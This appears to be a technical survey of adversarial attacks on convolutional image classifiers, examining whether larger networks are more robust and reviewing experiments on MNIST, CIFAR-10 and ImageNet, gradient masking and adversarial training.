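# Model capacity and adversarial robustness in convolutional networks, and the shape of decision boundaries near adversarial samples

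## Adversarial attacks, model capacity and decision boundaries

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the practice to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. The current literature on attacks against neural networks began about ten years later, with work by Szegedy and colleagues. One open question was whether bigger networks are harder to fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images, because it has to draw a more complicated boundary between the classes.

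A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. Most experiments on this question use the MNIST dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers), or the CIFAR-10 dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, at 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers). A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output. A non-linear function follows, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ that is large when the correct class $y$ gets a low probability.

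Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attacker can compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels to find how to change the image to increase the loss.

### Adversarial samples and the perturbation limit

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition that most experiments use. Take an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $c$. A valid image $z$ is an adversarial sample for $x$ if

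$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f_k$ is the score of class $k$, $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit.

The largest-pixel-change norm, $\|z-x\|_\infty$, is the biggest change to any single number in the image, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The Euclidean norm, $\|z-x\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Common limits for the largest-pixel-change norm are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file (some papers just write "8"). A common limit for the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attack can meet the first CIFAR-10 limit and still exceed the second, since changing all 3,072 numbers of an image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74.

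The limit on the perturbation has to be small enough that the true class stays the same. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reasoned that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one brightness step, because the image file cannot record them. The limits in use are well above one step and rest on the looser judgement that a person would still read the image the same way. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that limit.

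Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack at a stated limit.

### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no perturbation within the pixel limit could raise it more. FGSM is also the worst-case attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate to 99%. A network's loss is nonlinear in the pixels, so one large step can overshoot.

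Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the limit back to it. Attackers usually start from a random point within the limit, and may restart several times and keep the best result.

The CW attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest perturbation that works. For a chosen wrong class $t$ it minimises

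$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The second term falls as the score of $t$ overtakes all the others, $\kappa$ sets the lead the attacker wants, and a binary search finds a suitable weight $c$. Later work mostly adopted the gap between scores. In a results table, "CW" at a fixed perturbation limit often means PGD run on that gap instead of the usual loss, which is how Mądry and colleagues used it.

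AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a ratio of score differences. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the common test for comparing defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it to rank more than 120 defences.

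### Gradient masking

An attack can fail even when an adversarial sample exists, so the robust accuracy measured with any attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Gradient masking makes this bound very loose, because the adversarial samples still exist but the gradients are useless for finding them.

PGD can fail simply because of the scale of a network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the highest score highest, so every decision and every adversarial sample stays the same. But the softmax probability of the winning class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model in roughly this condition. It kept 79.67% accuracy under their PGD variant with the ordinary loss, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its scores by a constant made plain PGD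 much more effective.

This can happen unintentionally. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports it for a small, undefended CIFAR-10 network. The CW attack succeeded on every image when it used the raw scores, but on only 88.62% when it used quantities computed after the softmax. This can distort comparisons between networks of different sizes. If larger networks also produce more extreme scores, they can look more robust under a weak attack for that reason alone.

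Published defences have failed this way repeatedly. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. It also lists symptoms of masking, including one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the network that beat attacks with it, and attacks that sometimes fail even with no perturbation limit.

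### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on unperturbed images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere within the perturbation limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

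In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation of an image while the network's parameters stay fixed. The trainer then solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that limit the damage from that perturbation. To do this, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then makes an ordinary training update on the perturbed batch. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for ReLU networks, or for a maximum that PGD only approximates, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) show in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that with $T$ attack steps, each batch needs $T+1$ forward and backward passes, compared with one in standard training.

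Capacity affects the outer problem because it limits which functions the network can represent. For a given dataset and perturbation limit, those functions determine how much adversarial loss remains even after both problems are solved perfectly. If none of them correctly classifies every image and all its allowed perturbations, no training procedure will produce a fully robust network.

### Capacity and its proxies

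A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent by varying its parameters. A linear classifier has little capacity. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it cannot stay constant near each training image and still give different outputs to different images, whereas a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any function that does both. However, training may not find such a function.

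Nobody can directly measure the range of functions a network of realistic size can represent, so experiments report the number of parameters, the width (filters per convolutional layer) or the depth (number of layers) as proxies. These proxies can disagree, because doubling the depth and doubling the width can increase the parameter count by quite different amounts. In the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, the second convolutional layer has 64 filters of 3 by 3 applied to 64 input channels, which gives $9 \times 64 \times 64 + 64 = 36{,}928$ parameters. Adding another such layer adds the same number again. Doubling the width, so that 128 filters are applied to 128 channels, increases the one layer to 147,584 parameters, about four times as many.

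The parameter count also depends heavily on parts of the network that width and depth, as defined here, do not describe. The four convolutional layers have 260,160 parameters in total. If the convolutions do not pad the edges of the image, the fully connected layer that follows has 819,456, more than three times as many. Extra parameters also need not widen the range of functions a network can compute. Two linear layers with no ReLU between them can compute only what a single linear layer could. A finding that "larger networks are more robust" therefore means little unless we know which parts of the network were enlarged.

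### The decision boundary and the distance to it

The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$ and no other class scores higher. Ignoring exact ties, a correctly classified image has an adversarial sample within the limit $\varepsilon$ whenever the boundary around its class is less than $\varepsilon$ away.

For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. Write the difference between the two scores as $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, so that the boundary is where $f$ equals zero. A perturbation $\delta$ reaches it when $w\cdot\delta = -f(x)$. Under the Euclidean norm, $|w\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points along $w$. Under the pixel norm, $|w\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\|w\|_1\|\delta\|_\infty$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, with equality when every pixel moves by the same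 amount in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The shortest distances are therefore

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}\ \text{(Euclidean limit)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}\ \text{(pixel limit)}.$$

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove the general version for all $\ell_p$ norms.

A two-pixel image $x = (0.6, 0.7)$ has $f(x) = 1.8 + 2.8 - 3.9 = 0.7$ when $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -3.9$. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is $0.7/5 = 0.14$, and the nearest boundary point is $(0.516, 0.588)$. The pixel distance is $0.7/7 = 0.10$, reached at $(0.5, 0.6)$, where both pixels have dropped by 0.10. This is the FGSM step, which explains why FGSM is exact for linear models.

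The pixel and Euclidean distances are similar for an image with two pixels, but the pixel distance can be much smaller when there are many. Tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. If all $d$ weights have the same size, $\|w\|_1$ is $\sqrt d$ times $\|w\|_2$, so for a CIFAR-10 image the pixel distance is about 1/55 of the Euclidean one.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions, and on each region it computes a single function of the form $w\cdot x + b$ for each class. The distance formula is exact if the nearest boundary point lies in the same region as the image, and otherwise it is an approximation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this approximation in an attack that treats the network as linear at the current point, steps to the predicted boundary, and repeats until the class changes. The accuracy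 of the approximation depends on the boundary's curvature, or how sharply it bends.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of size and robustness tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

- Size alone gives robustness. Among networks with standard training, the larger ones have higher robust accuracy. The early version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues has an observation headed "Capacity alone helps", though it covers only one-step attacks.
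- Adversarial training needs and rewards size. Small networks cannot fit the perturbed images, and larger ones gain more robust accuracy from the same procedure. This is the main claim of Mądry and colleagues, who first wrote that robust networks need a "significantly larger capacity"; in a later version Mądry and colleagues dropped "significantly".
- Adversarial samples lie where the decision surface is unusually complex. Near them the boundary bends more sharply, or the linear regions are smaller and more numerous, than near ordinary images.

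Both claims about size could be true even if the claim about complex surfaces is false, as a drawing by Mądry and colleagues shows. A straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through some of the squares around them, which mark how far each pixel may change. To keep every square on its proper side, the boundary has to wind between them, which takes more capacity. The adversarial samples are in the corners that the straight line cuts off, so they lie near the simple boundary, and the more complicated boundary eliminates them.

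## Madry et al.'s capacity experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Three points in a plane are enough to check the argument behind the drawing of squares. Two belong to class A, at $(0, 0.5)$ and $(4, 0.5)$, and one belongs to class B, at $(2, 0.2)$. If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most $r$, a robust classifier must give the same answer on the whole square of half-width $r$ around each point.

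The horizontal line $x_2 = 0.35$ separates the classes, and no square crosses it while $r < 0.15$. No other straight line works for a larger $r$. If both class A squares lie on one side of a line, so does everything between them, including a square of the same size around their midpoint $(2, 0.5)$. That square is directly above the class B square, with the centres 0.3 apart, so the two touch at $r = 0.15$. At $r = 0.2$ the attacker can move the class B point up to $(2, 0.4)$, across the line $x_2 = 0.35$.

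A bent line can protect much larger squares, because the classes are 2 apart horizontally. The line

$$x_2 = 12\,\big(1-|x_1-2|\big)$$

rises to a steep peak above the class B point. With class B below the line and class A above it, all three squares are safe at $r = 0.9$. Steeper peaks get as close as we like to $r = 1$, where squares of different classes touch and no classifier can protect them. A linear classifier cannot draw this line. Two ReLU units are enough for the bend, since $|x_1-2|$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1)$.

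The bend adds no robustness below $r = 0.15$, where the straight line is already perfectly robust. We therefore can't tell from the geometry alone whether real images need a more complicated boundary at the usual perturbation limits. Standard training may also pick a bad line. The line $x_2 = 0.45$ classifies all three points correctly, but an attacker can cause an error by moving a class A point slightly more than 0.05. Moving the line down fixes this without extra capacity, so an adversarial sample doesn't show that a network is too small.

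Mądry and colleagues call their drawing "conceptual" in its caption. They inferred the more complicated boundary from the accuracy and loss of networks of different sizes, and never measured the shape of a trained network's boundary, though other researchers later measured its curvature. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) includes a trained version of the drawing. Standard training on scattered points in the plane left misclassified spots inside squares of half-width 0.08 around them, and robust training removed all of these spots. This confirms that training can find such a boundary, but theorems are needed to establish how large the network must be.

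### The networks and the training methods

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, each followed by 2×2 max pooling, and one fully connected hidden layer. In the smallest version, scale 1, the convolutional layers have 2 and 4 filters and the hidden layer has 64 units. Mądry and colleagues doubled all three numbers four times, reaching 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units at scale 16. Each doubling roughly quadruples the parameter count, and the number of weights leading into the hidden layer grows from 12,544 to about 3.2 million over the full range. The perturbation limit was 0.3 per pixel, and PGD took 40 steps of 0.01.

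On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. compared only two network sizes. The narrow network was a standard ResNet, a convolutional network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. The wide network had ten times as many filters in its three main stages (160, 320 and 640), so most of its layers had about a hundred times as many weights. The perturbation limit was 8/255. PGD took 7 steps during training and up to 20 in testing, with a step size of 2/255.

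"Capacity" therefore means width in both experiments. Depth stayed fixed, and the CIFAR-10 trend rests on two points.

Mądry and colleagues trained each network separately on unperturbed, FGSM and PGD images. The table shows accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column is the average loss on the kind of image the network was trained on.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
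|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

### Width without PGD training

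The observation headed "Capacity alone helps" is based on the first two rows, where widening the network raised FGSM accuracy by 5.2 points and PGD accuracy from 0.8% to 3.5%. The PGD gain makes almost no practical difference, since the wider network, with about a hundred times as many weights in most layers, still misclassified 96.5% of the images under PGD attack.

On MNIST, even the gain against the one-step attack, FGSM, is doubtful. In a separate experiment, Mądry and colleagues used standard training on a network with 32 and 64 filters and on another with twice as many. FGSM accuracy was 3.9% for the smaller network and 7.2% for the larger, and PGD accuracy was 0.0% for both. But elsewhere in the paper they report 6.4% FGSM accuracy for a standard-trained network with 32 and 64 filters. That is a difference of 2.5 points between two networks of the same design, not much less than the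 3.3 points that doubling the filters seemed to add.

*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the MNIST doubling experiment and reported that, with standard training, PGD accuracy was 0.00% at every scale from 1 to 16. These experiments therefore provide very little support for the claim that size alone gives robustness.

Training on FGSM images shows how a weak attack can mislead. Both CIFAR-10 networks scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack makes images harder to classify. FGSM produces a narrow range of perturbations, and the networks overfitted to them, a failure known as label leaking. Under PGD, both networks misclassified every image. If Mądry and colleagues had tested only with FGSM, the wider network's higher robust accuracy (95.1%, against 90.9%) and halved training loss would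 have looked like strong evidence that capacity improves robustness. Kurakin and colleagues had already reported that capacity matters for adversarial training on ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, but their work focused on one-step attacks.

### Width with PGD training

The last two rows of the table are much better evidence that adversarial training needs a large network than that it gains from extra size.

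Widening the network cut the loss on perturbed training images from 1.11 to 0.0218, a factor of about fifty. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.30, so the narrow network did not come close to fitting these images, although it easily fitted unperturbed ones, with a loss of 0.00357. The wide network did fit the perturbed images, and the conference version of the paper reports that it reached 100% accuracy on the training images under a PGD attack.

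Robust accuracy on test images rose by only 2.1 points, from 43.7% to 45.8%, while the loss fell fiftyfold. The gain is probably real, since the sampling error on the difference is about 0.7 points with 10,000 test images. The table has no repeated training runs, but *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) reports repeated runs with other CIFAR-10 networks, with standard deviations below half a point under PGD. The wide network classified every perturbed training image correctly but fewer than half of the perturbed test images, so more width could hardly have improved the fit. The remaining problem was a failure to generalise, which later work on robust overfitting and the need for data took up.

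The gain from width also shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 4.4 points under FGSM to 2.9 under 7-step PGD and 2.1 under 20-step PGD. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so part of the 2.1-point gain might disappear under a stronger attack.

Clean accuracy rose much more than robust accuracy, from 79.4% in the narrow network to 87.3% in the wide one. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.525, so an attacker could cause errors on a slightly larger share of the images the wide network would otherwise classify correctly. This ratio is a limited measure, because a network that always gives the same answer has a perfect ratio of 1, but it does show that most of the benefit went to clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. On this evidence, width mainly reduced the clean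 accuracy lost to adversarial training and added only a little robustness.

### The small networks that collapsed

Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained with PGD on MNIST ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although standard training made the same networks accurate. They argued that these networks lacked the capacity to be both accurate and robust, so PGD training sacrificed accuracy.

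The numbers come from a replication by Ye and colleagues, which also gives a reason to doubt the explanation. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then PGD accuracy, in per cent. For the last column, Ye and colleagues started with a larger network and removed whole filters during adversarial training until it reached the size in that row. The column gives the most robust result for each size.

| Scale | Filters and hidden units | Standard training | Adversarial training | Pruned from a larger network |
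|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 64 | 98.25 / 0.00 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.31 / 92.16 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 128 | 98.72 / 0.00 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.31 / 93.93 |
| 4 | 8, 16, 256 | 99.07 / 0.00 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.87 / 94.77 |
| 8 | 16, 32, 512 | 99.20 / 0.00 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 99.01 / 95.44 |
| 16 | 32, 64, 1,024 | 99.31 / 0.00 | 99.02 / 94.65 | – |

A network that answers "1" every time scores 11.35% on the MNIST test set, because that is the share of 1s in it. Networks at scales 1 and 2 got stuck at this accuracy, but a network at scale 4 did not. Taken alone, the adversarial training column appears to show a capacity threshold.

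A network pruned to scale 1 classifies 97.31% of clean images and 92.16% of PGD images correctly, which makes it slightly more robust than the scale 4 network trained directly. Small networks can therefore represent a robust classifier, but ordinary adversarial training fails to find it. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the result, since perturbations made on the larger networks reduced the pruned network's accuracy less than PGD run directly on it.

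Starting weights matter as well. Ye and colleagues adversarially trained scale 2 networks, without pruning, using initial weights from larger networks. Weights from the scale 8 network led to 97.36% clean and 90.19% PGD accuracy, but those from the scale 4 and scale 16 networks led to the same collapse as before. At scale 1 they also tried seven initialisation methods with several optimisers, ten times each, and almost every run collapsed.

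Liu and colleagues used the same MNIST design with a larger perturbation limit of 0.4, and got small networks to train by changing only the schedule for that limit. Networks at scales 2 and 4 failed to converge when the limit was constant throughout training, but reached competitive robust accuracy when it rose gradually from zero.

Madry et al. also describe how adversarial training can make a network give a constant output. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training tends to favour dead units because no perturbation can change their output. If every unit in one layer dies, the later layers receive a constant input and give a constant output, while the earlier layers receive no gradient and stop learning. This happens more easily in small networks because their layers have fewer units.

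For a linear classifier, on the other hand, collapse can be the best available solution. Liu and colleagues prove that above some perturbation limit, a linear classifier's adversarial loss is lowest when all its weights are zero. In the three-point example this happens at 0.15 again. Label class A as $y=1$ and class B as $y=-1$, and give the two classes equal weight. Under the worst perturbation, the classifier's margin on a point is

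$$m = y\,(w\cdot x+b) - r\|w\|_1,$$

and the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The class averages differ only in the second coordinate, by 0.3. Moving from zero to small weights $w$ therefore changes the average loss by about

$$\tfrac12\big(r\|w\|_1 - 0.15\,w_2\big).$$

When $r$ is at least 0.15, this is never negative, whatever the direction of $w$. Because the loss is convex, larger weights can't lower it either. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier ignores its input, which is the sacrifice Mądry and colleagues described. The theorem doesn't carry over to networks with hidden layers, whose loss isn't convex, and the pruned networks show that a much better solution existed for the small MNIST networks.

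Some benefit of size remains after pruning. Pruned networks at scale 8 were about 3 points more robust than those at scale 1, and both began as larger networks, so adversarial training still initially needed the extra width. In general, pruning is not a reliable substitute for size. Pavlitska and Grolig (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, describe greater capacity as a known way to improve robustness and note that some experiments on compressed networks contradict one another.

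### Transfer attacks

An attacker without access to a network can train a similar one, craft perturbations against it, and hope they also work on the target. Madry et al. tested such transfer attacks between pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights, and concluded that more capacity makes the attacks less effective.

On MNIST, doubling the number of filters in networks with standard training raised the target network's accuracy under transferred PGD perturbations from 26.0% to 35.0%. With FGSM training, it rose from 54.1% to 60.6%. As capacity grew, the gradients of the source and target networks at the same image also became less similar in direction, which would explain why a perturbation made for one works less well on the other.

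The CIFAR-10 results are much less consistent. When both networks in a pair were PGD-trained, the target kept 57.7% accuracy if both were narrow and 64.2% if both were wide. With standard training, accuracy was 6.6% for narrow pairs and 0.0% for wide pairs, and with FGSM training it was 40.3% and 0.0%. Mądry and colleagues describe the cases where a wide target did worse as "few close exceptions", but a drop from 40.3% to 0.0% is not close. Their comparison keeps the source network fixed and changes only the target, so it does not show how much more damaging the wide standard-trained and FGSM-trained networks are as sources.

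Even the improvement with PGD training mostly follows clean accuracy. Dividing the transfer results by the clean accuracies in the main table gives about 0.73 for the narrow pair and 0.74 for the wide one. The transfer experiments therefore add little evidence that width itself makes a network harder to attack.

### The MNIST model's Euclidean robustness

The largest MNIST network, trained with PGD on perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, became a standard example of a robust model. Its accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Mądry and colleagues at first also wrote that it retained significant resistance to Euclidean perturbations, with quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. That would be remarkable, since a perturbation of that size can turn 20 black pixels completely white.

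In a later version, Mądry and colleagues withdrew the claim. PGD had failed to find adversarial samples even at distances where the perturbation could change the true digit, so the measured robustness was implausible. They then ran a decision-based attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients, and found the model considerably less robust than PGD had indicated.

The likely cause is in the first layer. The trained model uses only three of that layer's 32 filters, and each of those has a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$ for each pixel $x$, which is zero until the pixel passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.3 still gives zero, so the filter works very well against a limit of 0.3 per pixel. A Euclidean limit lets the attacker raise a few pixels past the threshold, which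 would change the answer, but the gradient gives PGD no indication of this because it is also zero below the threshold.

Other work supports this account. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), an MNIST model trained against pixel-limited attacks appeared more robust to Euclidean PGD than one trained specifically against Euclidean attacks. The paper attributes this absurd result to gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports a strong correlation between threshold filters in MNIST networks and weakness to gradient-free attacks.

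Researchers disagree about how weak the model is. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found Euclidean adversarial perturbations as small as those for undefended networks. Mądry and colleagues maintain that their model is still more robust than a standard one. The lower estimate of robustness seems more trustworthy, because Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and kept the best result for each image, whereas Mądry and colleagues relied on one decision-based attack.

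These findings don't overturn the model's accuracy at the pixel limit it was trained for, which Schott and colleagues give as 88.79% under the best attack at the time. But they do make MNIST a poor test of whether robust boundaries must be complicated. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and Schott and colleagues found that the model did little better than a network whose input pixels they had rounded to 0 or 1. Thresholds alone aren't sufficient, though. When Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

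## Networks of different sizes trained without adversarial examples

In the MNIST doubling experiment, every network with standard training scored 0.00% under PGD, so the experiment could not show whether one size was more robust than another. Any comparison at the usual perturbation limits has the same problem, because a strong attack succeeds on nearly every image, whatever the size of the network. To see a difference, researchers have to lower the limit or weaken the attack. Lowering the limit does no harm, but weakening the attack brings back the risk of gradient masking, which can make larger networks look more robust than they are.

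Clean accuracy complicates the comparison too, because it usually rises with size. Suppose a small network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a larger one 90, and an attack succeeds on half of the correctly classified images in both cases. Robust accuracy is 40% for the small network and 45% for the large one, although their images are equally easy to attack. Two measures correct for this:

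$$R=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}},\qquad S=\frac{\text{images correct both with and without the attack}}{\text{images correct without the attack}}.$$

Both measures are 0.5 for both networks in the example. $R$ is higher than $S$ if the perturbation happens to correct some wrong answers.

Both measures can also be unfair to the more accurate network. Suppose its ten extra correct images are hard ones that it only just gets right, and the attack succeeds on all ten. If the attack has the same result on the other 80 images as it does in the small network, the large network keeps 40 of its 90 correct images. Both measures are then 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the small network, although no image has become easier to attack.

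### Width and depth on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the ratio $R$ to study Inception v3, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor $\rho$ between 0.5 and 2. For each $\rho$, they trained one network on unperturbed images and another with adversarial training. They chose a ratio because clean accuracy kept rising with $\rho$, though more and more slowly.

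With standard training, $R$ peaked at an intermediate width. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that networks gain robustness with size until they are large enough to "overfit in some respect". Clean accuracy was still rising beyond the peak, so it can't have caused the fall in $R$ there by inflating the results. The rise could have lowered $R$ slightly by adding fragile images, as in the example above. Each point also comes from a single trained network, so chance may have shifted the peak.

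With adversarial training, $R$ rose over the whole range. Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with images perturbed by a one-step attack, which changes the pixels to raise the probability of the least likely class. This attack doesn't use the correct label, so it largely avoids the label leaking that FGSM causes. At double width, $R$ approached 1 under one-step attacks. Under iterative attacks it still usually rose with width, but never came close to 1.

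The accuracies at normal width explain the difference. The table gives them for a perturbation limit of 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues report only one-step results for the deeper network, which has two extra Inception blocks.

| Network | Training | Clean | One step, least likely class | Iterated, least likely class | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 78.4% | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
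| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 77.6% | 74.5% | 3.0% | 23.5% |
| Deeper | Standard | 78.7% | 30.0% | – | – |
| Deeper | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.6% | – | – |

Adversarial training added 47 points under the one-step attack and about one point under its iterated version. The steady rise with width is therefore mostly in resistance to one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks, which brought no benefit, and speculated that much larger networks might be necessary.

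The two iterative attacks differ greatly in strength. Iterated FGSM left the standard network with 26.4% accuracy, while the attack on the least likely class left it with 1.8% at the same limit. Iterated FGSM therefore missed existing adversarial samples for about a quarter of the images, and a trend measured with it could easily be wrong. The stronger attack leaves so few images correctly classified at 8/255 that networks are hard to compare except at 2/255, the smallest limit in the experiment, where the standard network kept 23.3% accuracy.

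The extra blocks improved accuracy against the one-step attack by 2.8 points with standard training and 1.1 points with adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 and 0.5 points, which doesn't explain either gain. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that deeper networks benefit more from adversarial training, but depth improved the standard network's accuracy more at all four perturbation limits they tested. This comparison is not quite fair to adversarial training, because that network was already within about 3 points of its clean accuracy and had less room to improve. Both gains were measured against a one-step attack and may not carry over to PGD, which takes many steps.

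### A gain that disappeared under the CW attack

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, tested networks of increasing width against the FGSM, PGD and CW attacks. Each network had four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the researchers widened it by multiplying the number of filters by increasing factors. They used standard training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

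Wider networks were clearly more resistant to FGSM and PGD, but not to CW. Sun and colleagues concluded that extra capacity gives no real robustness. Their measure, $S$, includes only images that each network had classified correctly, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain under FGSM and PGD.

Gradient masking can explain why the larger networks appeared more robust to FGSM and PGD but not to CW. Sun and colleagues found that the median gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the pixels shrank as the networks grew. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of this gradient, so a small gradient hinders them only if the computer rounds it to zero. CW avoids this problem because it works on the raw scores. We can't tell from the median how many images had gradients that small, but masking would produce this difference between the attacks.

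Sun and colleagues also saw gradients shrink in another experiment, when they increased the amount of training data, and traced this to softmax probabilities close to 1. They argued that this was not gradient masking, because their networks contained no defensive mechanism. That argument fails because masking also occurs in undefended networks.

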